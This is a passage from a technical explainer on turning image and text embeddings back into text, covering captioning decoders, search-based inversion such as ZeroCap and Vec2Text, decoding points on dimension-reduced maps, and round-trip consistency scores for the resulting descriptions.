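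CapDec scored 91.8 on COCO, compared with 113.1 for ClipCap, which trained on captioned images. Noise didn't help when added to ClipCap's training, or when CapDec reconstructed sentences from their own text vectors. This suggests that noise helps by bridging the gap between image and text vectors, not just by improving training in general. Shifting vectors by the difference between the image and text centres worked better than adding small amounts of noise, but worse than adding the best amount. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) combines the two methods, removing the gap between the centres and then adding noise to cover what remains. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also matches the spread of the vectors in each dimension.

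Training with noise can make the decoded text a less reliable guide to the vector. If the noise often confuses two sentences' vectors, the decoder lowers its loss by favouring whichever sentence is more common in its training text, which strengthens the language prior. The training text also determines the style of the descriptions. When Nukrai and colleagues trained CapDec on romantic and on humorous captions, it produced romantic and humorous descriptions from CLIP's image vectors. When they trained it on captions from Flickr30k, a different collection of photographs, its COCO score fell from 91.8 to 27.3. They also suggest correcting for training sets that contain more male snowboarders than female ones by replacing "man" with "woman", along with their synonyms, in all the captions. That would improve a captioning product, but it would also change how the decoder describes a snowboarder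 when nothing in CLIP has changed.

DeCap moves the image vector instead. It stores the text vectors $m_1,\ldots,m_N$ of up to a million captions and replaces an image vector $v$ with a weighted average of them:

$$v_{\text{proj}} = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(m_i \cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(m_k \cdot v/\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, a caption gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of one whose similarity to the image is 0.05 lower, so the captions closest to the image dominate. The result is a mixture of real text vectors, which the decoder can handle. With COCO's captions as both training text and store, projection raised the CIDEr score from 25.7 to 91.2. Using only the nearest caption's vector gave 62.9.

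The stored captions influence the description. Li, Zhu and colleagues present this as a strength, because the projected vector takes in information from the captions. Their decoder, trained on Flickr30k captions, scored 44.4 on COCO. When they replaced the stored captions with COCO captions, the same decoder scored 63.1 on the same image vectors. But if most of the nearest captions for a picture of an empty slope mention a skier, the average will represent one too. If no stored caption mentions an object, the average can represent it only through captions about similar things.

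### V-SONAR

SONAR, from Meta, is a text autoencoder, in which one network turns a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and another turns the vector back into text. It therefore already has a trained decoder. Even when the vector came from text, though, the decoder can write a fluent sentence that reverses a relation. In an example from *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, an online post, a paragraph came back nearly word for word, but the reconstruction swapped the languages in a statement that one can embed a passage in French and decode it in English.

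*Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) adds images and video to a newer version of this space. Its system, V-SONAR, maps the output of Meta's Perception Encoder into SONAR's space. Training minimizes the squared distance between the mapped vector and SONAR's vector for the caption.

Only the decoder learns without captioned images. The map was trained on 12 million captioned images, 2 million videos with synthetic captions and 200,000 videos whose captions people had checked. A map that minimizes squared error also tends towards the average caption for inputs of a given kind, much as in the skier example. Qiu and colleagues chose Perception Encoder over DINO because it had already been trained alongside a text encoder, which makes the mapping easier. Their best version also updates the vision encoder, so its output no longer describes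 the original encoder's vectors. But freezing the encoder and training only a linear map worked nearly as well. On PE-Video, a set of captioned videos, this version scored 38.0 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions, compared with 40.1 for the full method.

The decoder itself loses relatively little. It scored 81 on PE-Video when given SONAR's vector for the human caption, and 39.0 in the main comparison when given V-SONAR's vector for the video. Some of that difference is harmless, since one video has many good captions. The best of the competing vision-language models, which ranged from one to three billion parameters, scored 30.0. Results are less clear on VATEX, where captions are shorter. V-SONAR scored 26.7 in the paper's table, against 47.8 for the best competitor, but its score is listed as 45.0 in the abstract on Meta's page for the paper.

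Qiu and colleagues tested whether decoded captions leave out information that the vector contains. They had a language model that works directly on SONAR vectors summarize long videos, using either V-SONAR's vectors or vectors of the captions decoded from them. The model did better with V-SONAR's vectors, and the difference was larger for longer videos. The captions had evidently lost information that the model could use.

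### Searching for text that matches

A search can describe a vector without a trained adapter. It proposes text, encodes it, and keeps changes that bring the text's vector closer to the target. Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) built *ZeroCap* this way from CLIP and GPT-2, without training either model.

ZeroCap starts from a prompt such as "Image of a" and adds one token at a time:

1. GPT-2 proposes its 512 most probable next tokens.
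2. CLIP's text encoder embeds the sentence so far with each candidate added, and ZeroCap compares each result with the image vector. A softmax with temperature 0.01 turns the similarities into a target distribution over the candidates.
3. Five steps of gradient descent adjust GPT-2's stored keys and values for the earlier words, which it uses to predict the next one. The adjustment minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}.$$

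The first term pulls GPT-2's prediction towards the target distribution and the second keeps it close to what GPT-2 would have predicted anyway. ZeroCap then chooses a token and repeats the procedure, keeping several partial sentences in play. The modality gap does little harm here, because the softmax only compares text vectors with one another, and a shared offset cancels as it does in CLIP's loss. (Tewel and colleagues also replaced the image vector with sums and differences of vectors.)

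ZeroCap's captions had a much wider vocabulary than ClipCap's, with 8,681 different words across COCO's test images compared with 1,650. ZeroCap also scored higher on CLIPScore, which measures CLIP's similarity between image and caption, at 0.87 to ClipCap's 0.77. The higher score is weak evidence of accuracy because ZeroCap searches for text that CLIP rates highly. On CIDEr, ZeroCap scored only 14.6 to ClipCap's 108.35, partly because it had not been trained to write like COCO's annotators.

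GPT-2 also contributes to these captions. For a photograph that another system described as a blue hat on a black table, ZeroCap wrote about a promotional cap from the Toronto Blue Jays and specified the season. CLIP's vector may well contain information about the team. The season looks more like a detail GPT-2 would add to a sentence about sports merchandise, and CLIP would need to penalize it strongly to remove it. Moayeri and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so a sentence that contradicts the picture could also score well.

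A search can omit a word for reasons unrelated to the image. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and CLIP extracts little meaning from "zeb" alone. Tewel and colleagues found that ZeroCap therefore described zebras as striped animals until they let it keep several partial sentences. Without this explanation, a reader might conclude that CLIP recognizes stripes but not the species.

Vec2Text revises whole passages instead of choosing one token at a time. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) built it for text embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, to find out whether a company that stores only embeddings could recover the documents. The goal is the text whose embedding is most similar to the target $e$:

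$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

where $\phi$ is the text encoder. One network makes a first guess from $e$. Vec2Text embeds the guess to get $\hat{e}$, and a second network receives $e$, $\hat{e}$, the difference $e-\hat{e}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a correction. The process repeats for up to 50 rounds. At each round it can try several corrections and keep those whose embeddings are closest to $e$.

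For 32-token passages embedded with GTR, an encoder for text search, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates raised that to 92.0%. From embeddings of clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of full names. These were fake names that other researchers had inserted in place of the patients' real ones, which the published dataset leaves out.

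Longer text is harder to recover. Of passages averaging 81 tokens, embedded with an OpenAI model, only 8.0% were recovered exactly, although the average cosine similarity to the target was 0.99. Two passages with almost the same embedding can therefore differ in wording. In the clinical notes, the surname "Arntson" became "Arpson", which looks as specific as the correct name.

To work on an image embedding, this method needs an encoder that maps text into the same space, which CLIP has and DINOv2 lacks. Even in CLIP's space, the image vector usually lies outside the region that text vectors occupy. The search would then have no exact match to find, and the correction network would receive a difference $e-\hat{e}$ that includes the modality gap, which was absent from its training. The 92% figure therefore applies to text embeddings and is not an estimate for images.

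### Looking up stored text

The simplest way to look up a description for a pooled embedding is to embed a large set of captions with CLIP and return the one most similar to the image. Li, Zhu and colleagues used this as a baseline for DeCap. On COCO, it scored 53.4 when it searched COCO's training captions and 25.6 when it searched captions from the web. Each caption it returns was written about a different picture, so it can contain details that don't apply, but no language model adds details of its own.

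LatentLens, from Krojer and colleagues, applies lookup to patch tokens inside a vision-language model, not to pooled embeddings. It runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the vectors of their words at eight layers. The vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" reflects the tower and the gold as well as the word itself. To describe a patch, LatentLens finds the stored vectors, from any of the eight layers, with the highest cosine similarity to the patch's vector, and returns the words and captions they came from.

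Earlier methods compare the patch with a fixed vocabulary. EmbeddingLens finds the nearest entry in the table of input word vectors, which worked for only 32% of patches, against 68% for LatentLens. LogitLens worked for 24%, because it applies the model's output layer, which predicts the next word. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while LogitLens would give "potato", a likely next word. Krojer and colleagues assembled nine of their 15 test models themselves, from three encoders and three language models.

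GPT-5 judged the descriptions and agreed fairly well with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The standard was lenient, because a patch counted as interpretable if any one of its top five words fitted, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 also saw only the matching words, without their sentences, so the score for "clocks" doesn't test whether the tower is stone or the clocks are gold. Those details come from the stored caption and may be wrong for the image.

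The choice of captions has a fairly small effect on how many patches can be interpreted. On three of the models, a random 1% of the store still gave interpretable words for 67.3% of patches, compared with 71.6% for the full store, although the descriptions became less precise. Results varied more between models. LatentLens could interpret 86% of patches in Molmo-7B-D but only about a third in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

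The DINOv2 results are the most surprising, because its patches were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP even though it was trained without any text. But LatentLens reads the patches after an adapter has converted them for the language model. Krojer and colleagues trained that adapter on detailed captions averaging 167 words, so it could have supplied much of the resemblance to language. Replacing the adapter with a linear map made no substantial difference, which limits how complicated its contribution can be, though a linear map can still pass on correlations from the captions. The encoders did differ on images of printed text, where LatentLens returned the printed words with CLIP but generic words such as "screenshot" with DINOv2.

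## What happens when embeddings are mapped to fewer dimensions and sampled?

Almost every vector described so far came from a real image or text. But a text decoder accepts any vector of the right length, so people can also decode a point between two images or an empty spot on a map of embeddings. Such a map reduces each vector to two numbers. To decode a position on it, people must first convert that position back into a vector of the length the decoder was trained on, such as 1,024 numbers. The text then depends on the conversion method as well as on the encoder and decoder.

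### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. If $\mu$ is the mean and the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ directions, the maps down and back are

$$z = U_k^\top (x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + U_k z.$$

PCA can map any point $z$ back to a full vector. Vectors that differ only in the discarded directions all map back to the same $\hat{x}$, which has the average value in each of those directions. If the embeddings of a red car and a blue car differ only in a discarded direction, both map back to the same vector, and a decoder can only guess the car's colour.

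Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, used PCA to examine CLIP's image vectors. Their system, unCLIP, includes a diffusion model that generates an image from a CLIP vector. They rebuilt the vectors of a few images from 20, 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 320 principal components, then generated an image from each rebuilt vector using the same random seed. The first components determined what kinds of objects were in the scene, and later ones determined their shapes and exact form. For one picture, the early components seemed to encode food and perhaps a container, while the later ones encoded tomatoes and a bottle.

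This evidence consists of a few pictures judged by eye, and the generator fills in whatever detail the 20-component vectors lack. PCA also orders components by variance, not importance. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) cautions that PCA assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure. For example, a rare object may be the main subject of one photograph and still affect only the late components.

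Ramesh and colleagues preserved "nearly all of the information" with 319 of the 1,024 components, by which they mean a reconstruction error below 1%. If that error is a share of the vector's squared length, the missing part could still be up to a tenth of the vector's length, and small details could be lost with it. The number of components needed also depends on the encoder. They trained theirs with SAM, an optimization method that sharply reduced the number of directions the embeddings used, so another version of CLIP may need more components.

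### Learned projections and autoencoders

A learned projection keeps information that helps with the task it was trained on. Lancaster's *SRT Browser Read-Out Head (118K)* (2026) averages the vectors at the image's positions in layer 52 of Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model. It subtracts the mean, multiplies the 5,120 numbers by a learned matrix to get 1,024, and scales the result to length 1. Lancaster trained the matrix on 118,287 COCO photographs and their captions, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's. The projection therefore favours differences that help match a photograph to its caption, and it can discard other content before the vector reaches a decoder.

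The original embedding can't be uniquely recovered from the 1,024 numbers. It can vary along at least 4,096 dimensions without changing the projected vector, and the scaling also removes the original length. Lancaster avoids this problem by training a version of the decoder in *SRT Verbalizer v1* to decode the projected vectors directly.

An autoencoder learns the way back along with the way down. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder turns each input $x$ into a small cloud of points with centre $m$ and spread $\sigma$. The decoder receives a random point from the cloud and rebuilds the input as $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes

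$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big),$$

where the second term pulls every cloud towards the same standard normal distribution. The clouds overlap and leave fewer gaps, so a randomly chosen point near the origin usually decodes to something plausible. This also works for text. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, describes Optimus, a VAE built from the language models BERT and GPT-2, which can write a sentence from a latent point alone.

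Mapping images to two dimensions and back loses a lot of information. In *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections*, Dennig, Geyer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce maps made by t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and to reconstruct the original data from those maps. One dataset was Fashion MNIST, which has 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They rescaled each pixel so that always guessing the average picture would give an error of about 1. The reconstruction errors were 0.459 for a separately trained network, 0.525 for an autoencoder and 0.556 for a VAE. The VAE generally gave the smoothest transitions across the map, but its pictures were fuzzier.

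The fuzziness follows partly from the squared error, which favours averages here as it does in V-SONAR. For pictures that land on the same map position $y$, the best output is

$$P^{-1}(y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid P(x)=y\,],$$

where $P$ is the map down. An average of different shirts is a blurred shirt. An average of embeddings doesn't look blurred, because nobody can look at it, but it has lost the same kind of detail.

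### UMAP

UMAP is a popular way to plot embeddings in two dimensions. As *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains, it links each vector to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges points in the plane so that their graph resembles the original. The axes have no meaning of their own, and there is no exact formula for converting a point in the plane back into an embedding.

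The UMAP software offers an approximate inverse. Its documentation page *Inverse transforms* demonstrates this on handwritten digits, where moving across the map turns a 1 into a 7 through believable shapes. Results are stranger in large gaps between clusters, such as the gap between shoes and trousers in a set of clothing pictures. Beyond the outermost points, the inverse often returns one of the original vectors unchanged. For physics simulations, *An adaptive sampling algorithm for data-generation to build a data-manifold* (2025) avoids this inverse because it can produce inputs outside the permitted range. The method instead uses the nearest known point, so the input is always valid but can't be new.

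Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that all the usual inverses from two dimensions cannot produce most possible vectors, because a smooth function from a plane into a high-dimensional space can only reach a curved surface within it. Their method stores 16 extra numbers for the information that the two-dimensional map loses, and trains them to carry as little information as possible about the map position. A user can then change those numbers to get different vectors from the same position. At a position with no data, the method estimates these numbers from nearby items, but there is no true vector to check the result against.

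### Lancaster's map of 40,000 photographs

Lancaster applies a text decoder to such a map in *A map of what a 27B understood*, an online demonstration. Each dot is one of 40,000 photographs, and UMAP has arranged their projected vectors of 1,024 numbers in two dimensions. Clicking on the map produces a sentence in three steps:

1. The software selects about 48 photographs whose dots are nearest to the click.
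2. It averages their 1,024-number vectors.
3. The adapter turns the average into soft tokens, and the frozen language model Qwen3-0.6B writes a sentence from them.

The click's two coordinates are used only to select photographs. The decoder receives the average of those photographs' original embeddings, so the sentence describes that average rather than the two-dimensional point. A click on blank space also selects photographs, so its sentence may describe a mixture from several clusters around the gap.

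Averaging has a predictable effect. Write each selected vector as $x_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is what the photographs have in common and $d_i$ is what sets photograph $i$ apart. The average is

$$\bar{x} = c + \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48} d_i.$$

Averaging keeps the common part at full strength. If the individual parts are unrelated, their average is about one seventh ($1/\sqrt{48}$) as long as a typical $d_i$. In a group of beach photographs, a kite that appears in one picture will almost vanish from the average. If 30 of the 48 show a surfer, the decoder may well mention one, though the other 18 photographs have none.

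The photographs near a click may also have less in common than the map suggests. *Read the map*, the guide to MIT's mapping tool Mantis, warns that points side by side on the screen aren't necessarily close together in the full space. If the 48 photographs include dogs from one part of the space and cats from another, the average could decode as a dog with a cat, even if no photograph shows both. Readers could discover this by looking at the 48 photographs, but not from Lancaster's published scores, because those come from the vectors of single photographs.

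The decoder also wrote the names of the map's regions, so they aren't independent evidence that its descriptions are right. When a visitor types a sentence, the map places it by its nearest neighbours among the photographs, even if no photograph shows what the sentence describes.

### SemCSE-Multi searches for a vector that fits

*SemCSE-Multi* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) decodes map positions differently. It works on scientific abstracts, not images, and gives each abstract a separate 150-number vector for each of several aspects, such as the species studied or the hypothesis tested. As in the image decoders, a trained adapter and a frozen language model turn each vector into a one-sentence summary.

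They draw the map with t-SNE, which minimizes

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in the full space, and $q_{ij}$ is their similarity on the map. Normally the full vectors are fixed and t-SNE moves the points on the map. To decode an empty position, Brinner and Zarrieß fix the map, add a point at that position, and adjust its full vector to minimize the same sum. The search starts from the average vector of the five nearest neighbours on the map and changes only the first 20 principal components. The resulting text describes a vector that t-SNE would plausibly place at the chosen position, though other vectors could map there too.

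They tested the method by leaving out one abstract at a time. They found where it would go on the map, removed it, built a new vector for the empty position, and measured how well the decoder predicted the missing abstract's summaries. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. These are some of the results with Llama 3 8B as the decoder:

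| Aspect | Abstract's own vector | Vector rebuilt from the map | Another abstract's vector | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 5.00 | 5.94 | 13.94 | 37.87 |
| General hypothesis | 5.86 | 8.16 | 22.52 | 53.88 |
| Disease | 6.28 | 11.76 | 25.20 | 30.08 |

The rebuilt vectors retained much of the right content. An abstract's own vector gives a lower loss (the logarithm of perplexity) than another abstract's vector, and the rebuilt vectors kept 83% of that advantage for species but only 55% for disease. Brinner and Zarrieß don't compare the rebuilt vectors with the plain average of the five neighbours, so it is unclear how much the search adds to Lancaster's simpler approach.

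The experiment tested only positions that were empty because the researchers had just removed an abstract from them. It supports decoding gaps of that kind, but it didn't test wide gaps between clusters, where there may be no abstract to find.

### Sampling around a vector and between two

Full vectors can also be sampled without drawing a map. The simplest method is to add random noise to a known vector and decode the result, repeating this several times. If the noise is equal in every direction, the vector quickly leaves the region that real images occupy. In the CLIP model that Ramesh and colleagues used, embeddings show almost no variation along 705 of the 1,024 principal directions, yet those directions would receive on average 69% of the noise's squared length. Scaling the noise in each principal direction to the embeddings' natural spread avoids this problem.

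The size of the region that yields the same description also depends on the decoder. CapDec's decoder, which was trained with noise, might produce "a dog on a sofa" across a wide region, even if the encoder makes finer distinctions there.

A related method holds the vector fixed and varies the decoder's random choices. Ramesh and colleagues generated several pictures from the CLIP vector of one painting. A clock appeared in all of them, while less essential details changed. The vector probably did not fix the details that changed. Consistency is weaker evidence that the vector fixed a detail, because the generator could tend to produce that detail anyway. Sampling several sentences from one vector with a text decoder gives a similar check on which words are guesses.

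To move between two images, Ramesh and colleagues use spherical interpolation. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$x(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Spherical interpolation keeps the vector's length at 1 along the whole path. A plain average of two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 points in the same direction as the spherical midpoint, but its length is only 0.81. Pictures generated from points along the path blended the content and style of both images. The blend comes only partly from CLIP, because the picture generator also affects how, for example, a dog and a lamp are combined.

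### Sampling from a fitted distribution

A third option is to fit a probability distribution to many real vectors and draw new ones from it. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) provide the tools for this in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, although they mainly use them to score images and to move between them. Whitening rotates the vectors onto their principal directions and rescales each direction to have a variance of 1:

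$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top(x-\mu), \qquad x = V\Lambda^{1/2}y + \mu.$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal directions, and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them. In the experiments, whitening keeps all 768 dimensions of the CLIP vectors, so it can be inverted exactly. If whitened vectors follow a standard normal distribution, we can draw 768 independent standard normal numbers and invert the whitening to get a new CLIP vector.

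On 5,000 COCO images, over 98% of the whitened coordinates passed two tests for a normal distribution. A follow-up, *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026), offers a theoretical explanation. According to the summary in *Shared Gaussianization* (2026), it proves that, under certain assumptions, low-dimensional projections of vectors trained with a contrastive loss become normal as the vectors' dimension grows. But these results concern one or a few coordinates at a time, and each coordinate can look normal even if only some combinations of coordinates occur in photographs.

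The lengths of the vectors suggest that the fit is imperfect. A standard normal vector with 768 coordinates has an average length of about 27.7, and Betser and colleagues measured 27.43 for images. But the standard deviation of the lengths should be only about 0.7, and they measured 3.94. They list a theoretical value of 3.96, but their formula seems to give that number only if the measured average length replaces the theoretical one. The distances of real images from the centre therefore vary over five times as much as those of random samples would, and the samples would miss both the most ordinary and the most unusual images.

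Distance from the centre also seems to be related to how specific the content is. Under the normal model, the log-likelihood of a whitened vector is

$$\ell(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d\log 2\pi + \|y\|^2\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so vectors closer to the centre count as more likely. In the examples that Betser and colleagues give for text vectors, changing "woman" to "bride" lowered the likelihood, and removing names raised it. The centre itself is the single most likely point, yet almost no real vector lies near it. This is possible because there is so much more room further out.

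Ramesh and colleagues fitted a more flexible distribution using a network they call a prior, which generates a CLIP image vector to suit a given caption. With the prior, the FID was 7.99 (lower is better). Using the caption's text vector directly as if it were an image vector gave an FID of 16.55. The generator still produced pictures from the text vectors, but the pictures resembled real images less closely.

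### Why the text becomes generic

Averages lead to generic text because the next-word loss teaches a decoder to match how often each word appears in the captions of images with similar vectors. Suppose that for some vector, 40% of those captions start with "a man", 25% with "a woman", 20% with "a dog" and 15% with "a child". A decoder that always picks the most probable word will write "a man", followed by whatever men most often do in captions. The finished sentence may not fit any of the images.

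An average also gives the decoder less individual content. Once centred and rescaled for Lancaster's decoder, a typical photograph's vector has a length of about 1. The average of 48 unrelated photographs would have a length of about 0.14, close to the zero vector that represents the mean of the whole training set. For that mean, *SRT Verbalizer v1* always produces the same fluent sentence, about a man on a bench next to a basket. Neighbouring photographs share content, so their average is further from zero, but averaging still moves the vector toward zero.

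Training doesn't cover points far outside the data. Lancaster reports that the decoder's captions for these points drift towards a generic scene instead of visibly failing. This is probably because the frozen language model produces fluent text from a wide range of inputs, while the adapter has only learned to steer it towards COCO captions. UMAP's inverse may instead return an existing vector, which the decoder would turn into a specific and convincing description of the wrong thing.

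Betser and colleagues show that a natural-looking output is little evidence of faithful decoding. They negated each image vector, both in CLIP's ordinary space and in the whitened space, and used unCLIP to generate images from the results. Vectors negated in the ordinary space produced blocky noise, with 55.5% of pixel values at the extremes, compared with 4.2% in real photographs. Negating an ordinary CLIP vector also negates the large part that all images share, so the result lies far from any real image. Vectors negated in the whitened space produced natural-looking images, with 6.4% of pixel values at the extremes. But a photograph has no correct opposite, so these images can't be correct, however natural they look.

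The same applies to a fluent sentence decoded from an empty point. Testing whether content is present requires comparing the vectors of images with and without it, and an empty point has no images to compare. The sentence shows how the decoder responds to a vector that the encoder may never produce for any image.

Suppose the point halfway between a photograph of a dog and one of a surfer decodes as "a dog on a surfboard". The language model could have combined partial information about a dog and a surfer into a familiar phrase. To test whether the encoder represents surfing dogs there, one could encode real photographs of them and check whether they land closer to the point than photographs of dogs on the beach without a board. Generated images could be used if no suitable photographs exist, but they may land in a different place for reasons unrelated to the dog or the surfboard. Betser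 and colleagues found that when unCLIP redrew COCO images from their CLIP vectors, the new images tended to have less likely vectors than the originals.

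## Does the decoded text agree with the vector it came from?

Researchers can test a description by encoding the text back into a vector and measuring how close that vector is to the original. This round-trip test needs only the original vector, the text and a suitable text encoder, so it can be used even when the vector didn't come from an image.

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, call the result semantic consistency and define it as

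$$SC(o, w) = d(P(o), w).$$

Here $w$ is the original vector, $o$ is the text decoded from it, $P$ is an encoder that maps text into the same space as $w$, and $d$ is a distance or a similarity. In this case $d$ is cosine similarity, so a higher score means closer agreement. ZeroCap and Vec2Text search for text that maximizes much the same quantity.

### ELM, a decoder for films

The Embedding Language Model (ELM) is a decoder that describes films rather than photographs. The films come from MovieLens 25M, a collection of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films. Each film's vector is the average of a text encoder's outputs for its plot descriptions and reviews. Since these vectors come from text, the same encoder can serve as $P$, and there is no modality gap.

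ELM's design is close to ClipCap's. A two-layer adapter turns the film's vector into a single soft token for PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained ELM on 24 tasks, such as summarizing the plot, writing a negative review, inventing a scarier version and comparing two films. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the training answers from the film's title. ELM received the same instruction with the vector in place of the title and learned to produce the same answer.

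Training has two stages. The first 20,000 steps update only the adapter, and the next 300,000 update the language model as well. The first stage proved essential. In a toy problem, the model had to write "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). With everything trained together from the start, it still wrote the same word for both vectors after 100,000 steps, but training the adapter first let it learn the task in under 1,000.

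As in ClipCap, fine-tuning can strengthen the language prior. PaLM 2's original training text also presumably covers many of these films, so the model may be able to write a correct summary from a vector that only narrows down which film it is.

### Similarity scores and human ratings

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested ELM on films that were not in its training data. They also asked 100 people to rate 40 outputs per task, partly on whether the text was consistent with the film's plot. Average semantic consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across the tasks. These are some of the results:

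| Task | Semantic consistency | Plot consistency (raters, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch for the film | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Positive review | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Negative review | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sadder version of the plot | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Similarities and differences between two films | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| What two neighbouring films have in common | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The two measures often disagree, with a correlation of only about 0.34 across all 24 tasks. Some of the disagreement is harmless. A text about two films has no single correct vector, and a list of three shared attributes leaves out most of either plot, so even an accurate answer can land far from a film's vector. The "similarities" task is more worrying. It scored 0.86 for text that raters mostly found inconsistent with the plots, which is the kind of error a round-trip test should catch.

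Positive and negative reviews had almost the same semantic consistency, although they express opposite opinions. So the score seems to depend mostly on which film the text is about, and much less on the text's claims about that film.

Human ratings of plausibility can also reward the decoder's language prior. In a second experiment, on clothing and jewellery from Amazon, raters judged whether positive reviews could plausibly belong to a product. They gave ELM's reviews 0.91 and real customer reviews 0.85. Real customers mention unusual details, while a decoder tends to write what people usually write about that kind of product.

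### Points between films

Tennenholtz and colleagues also decoded vectors that don't belong to any film, many of them mixtures of a film's vector with that of *Forrest Gump*. Semantic consistency stayed high for every proportion they tried, though it tended to be lower for points further from both films. ELM scored well above PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 at the halfway point, but those models received the films' titles and a worked example instead of the vector, so they had no way to match their text to a particular point.

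One such midpoint, between *Forrest Gump* and *I, Robot*, produced a plot in which a kind, naive man in a small South Carolina town befriends a robot from a crashed spaceship. The plot is a sensible blend of the two films, but the man's name, Charlie Baileygates, belongs to the hero of a third, *Me, Myself & Irene*. A wrong name probably has little effect on the re-encoded vector, so a high score wouldn't rule out such errors.

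They also shifted vectors in directions learned from viewers' tags, which represent attributes such as "funny". Semantic consistency generally fell as the vectors moved further. This could mean that the text described the shifted vectors less well, or that no ordinary text has a vector so far out.

### What counts as a high score?

A raw cosine needs a baseline because of the large component that embeddings often share. Suppose that texts about unrelated films already score 0.80 on average. A score of 0.91 then covers

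$$\frac{0.91-0.80}{1-0.80} = 0.55,$$

or 55% of the remaining range. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects scores in this way, using the average similarity to mismatched vectors as the floor. ELM's results table gives no floor, so its 0.91 for summaries could be excellent or mediocre.

A correct description in different words won't score exactly 1, so the score of a good paraphrase is a more realistic maximum. If that is 0.93 in this invented example, 0.91 is 85% of the way from the score for unrelated text to the score for a paraphrase.

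RiverRider's *srt-nla-av-v1*, another of Lancaster's decoders, describes hidden states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B and comes with measurements of both ends. The score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos)$, computed after subtracting the mean, so a cosine of zero gives 0.5.

| Text | Score | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.510 | 0 |
| Decoder, most probable word at each step | 0.586 | 0.26 |
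| Closest of 2,000 stored texts | 0.715 | 0.71 |
| Decoder, best of 64 attempts | 0.777 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 1 |

The decoder's standard output scored better than random text but worse than a stored text written about something else. A comparison with random text alone would not have revealed the second result. The decoder's best score, 0.777, came from generating 64 texts and keeping the one with the best score, so it partly reflects the selection.

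### Does the text support correct predictions?

Tennenholtz and colleagues also define behavioural consistency, which measures whether someone could use the text to make correct predictions. They needed it for a second version of ELM, which describes the tastes of MovieLens users. The dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts how the user would rate that film. The user vectors come only from ratings, so there is no ready-made text encoder to turn a description back into a vector.

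ELM turns the user's vector into a profile of ten bullet points. A separate program then ranks a set of films by how well they match the profile, and the test compares this ranking with the user's own ratings:

$$BC(o_u, u) = \text{RankingScore}(R_u, \rho(o_u)),$$

where $o_u$ is the profile, $\rho(o_u)$ is the ranking based on it and $R_u$ is the ranking from the user's ratings. For the film tasks, they reversed the procedure and ranked users by how much they would like the described film. The rank correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

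A similar test could work for an encoder such as DINOv2, which has no text encoder either. A person could read the decoded text and try to pick the original photograph from a set.

Two details weaken the results. The ranking program used the same text encoder as the semantic consistency test, so both measures can miss differences that the encoder doesn't capture. Tennenholtz and colleagues also counted unrated films as zero stars. The average user had rated only about 150 of the 62,000 films, so the score may largely reward guessing which films a person has rated at all.

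Behavioural consistency also rose when the researchers pushed users' vectors further towards a taste such as funny films. They suggest this is because extreme tastes are easier to predict. If so, the score could have risen without the profiles getting any better.

### Decoding the same vector again

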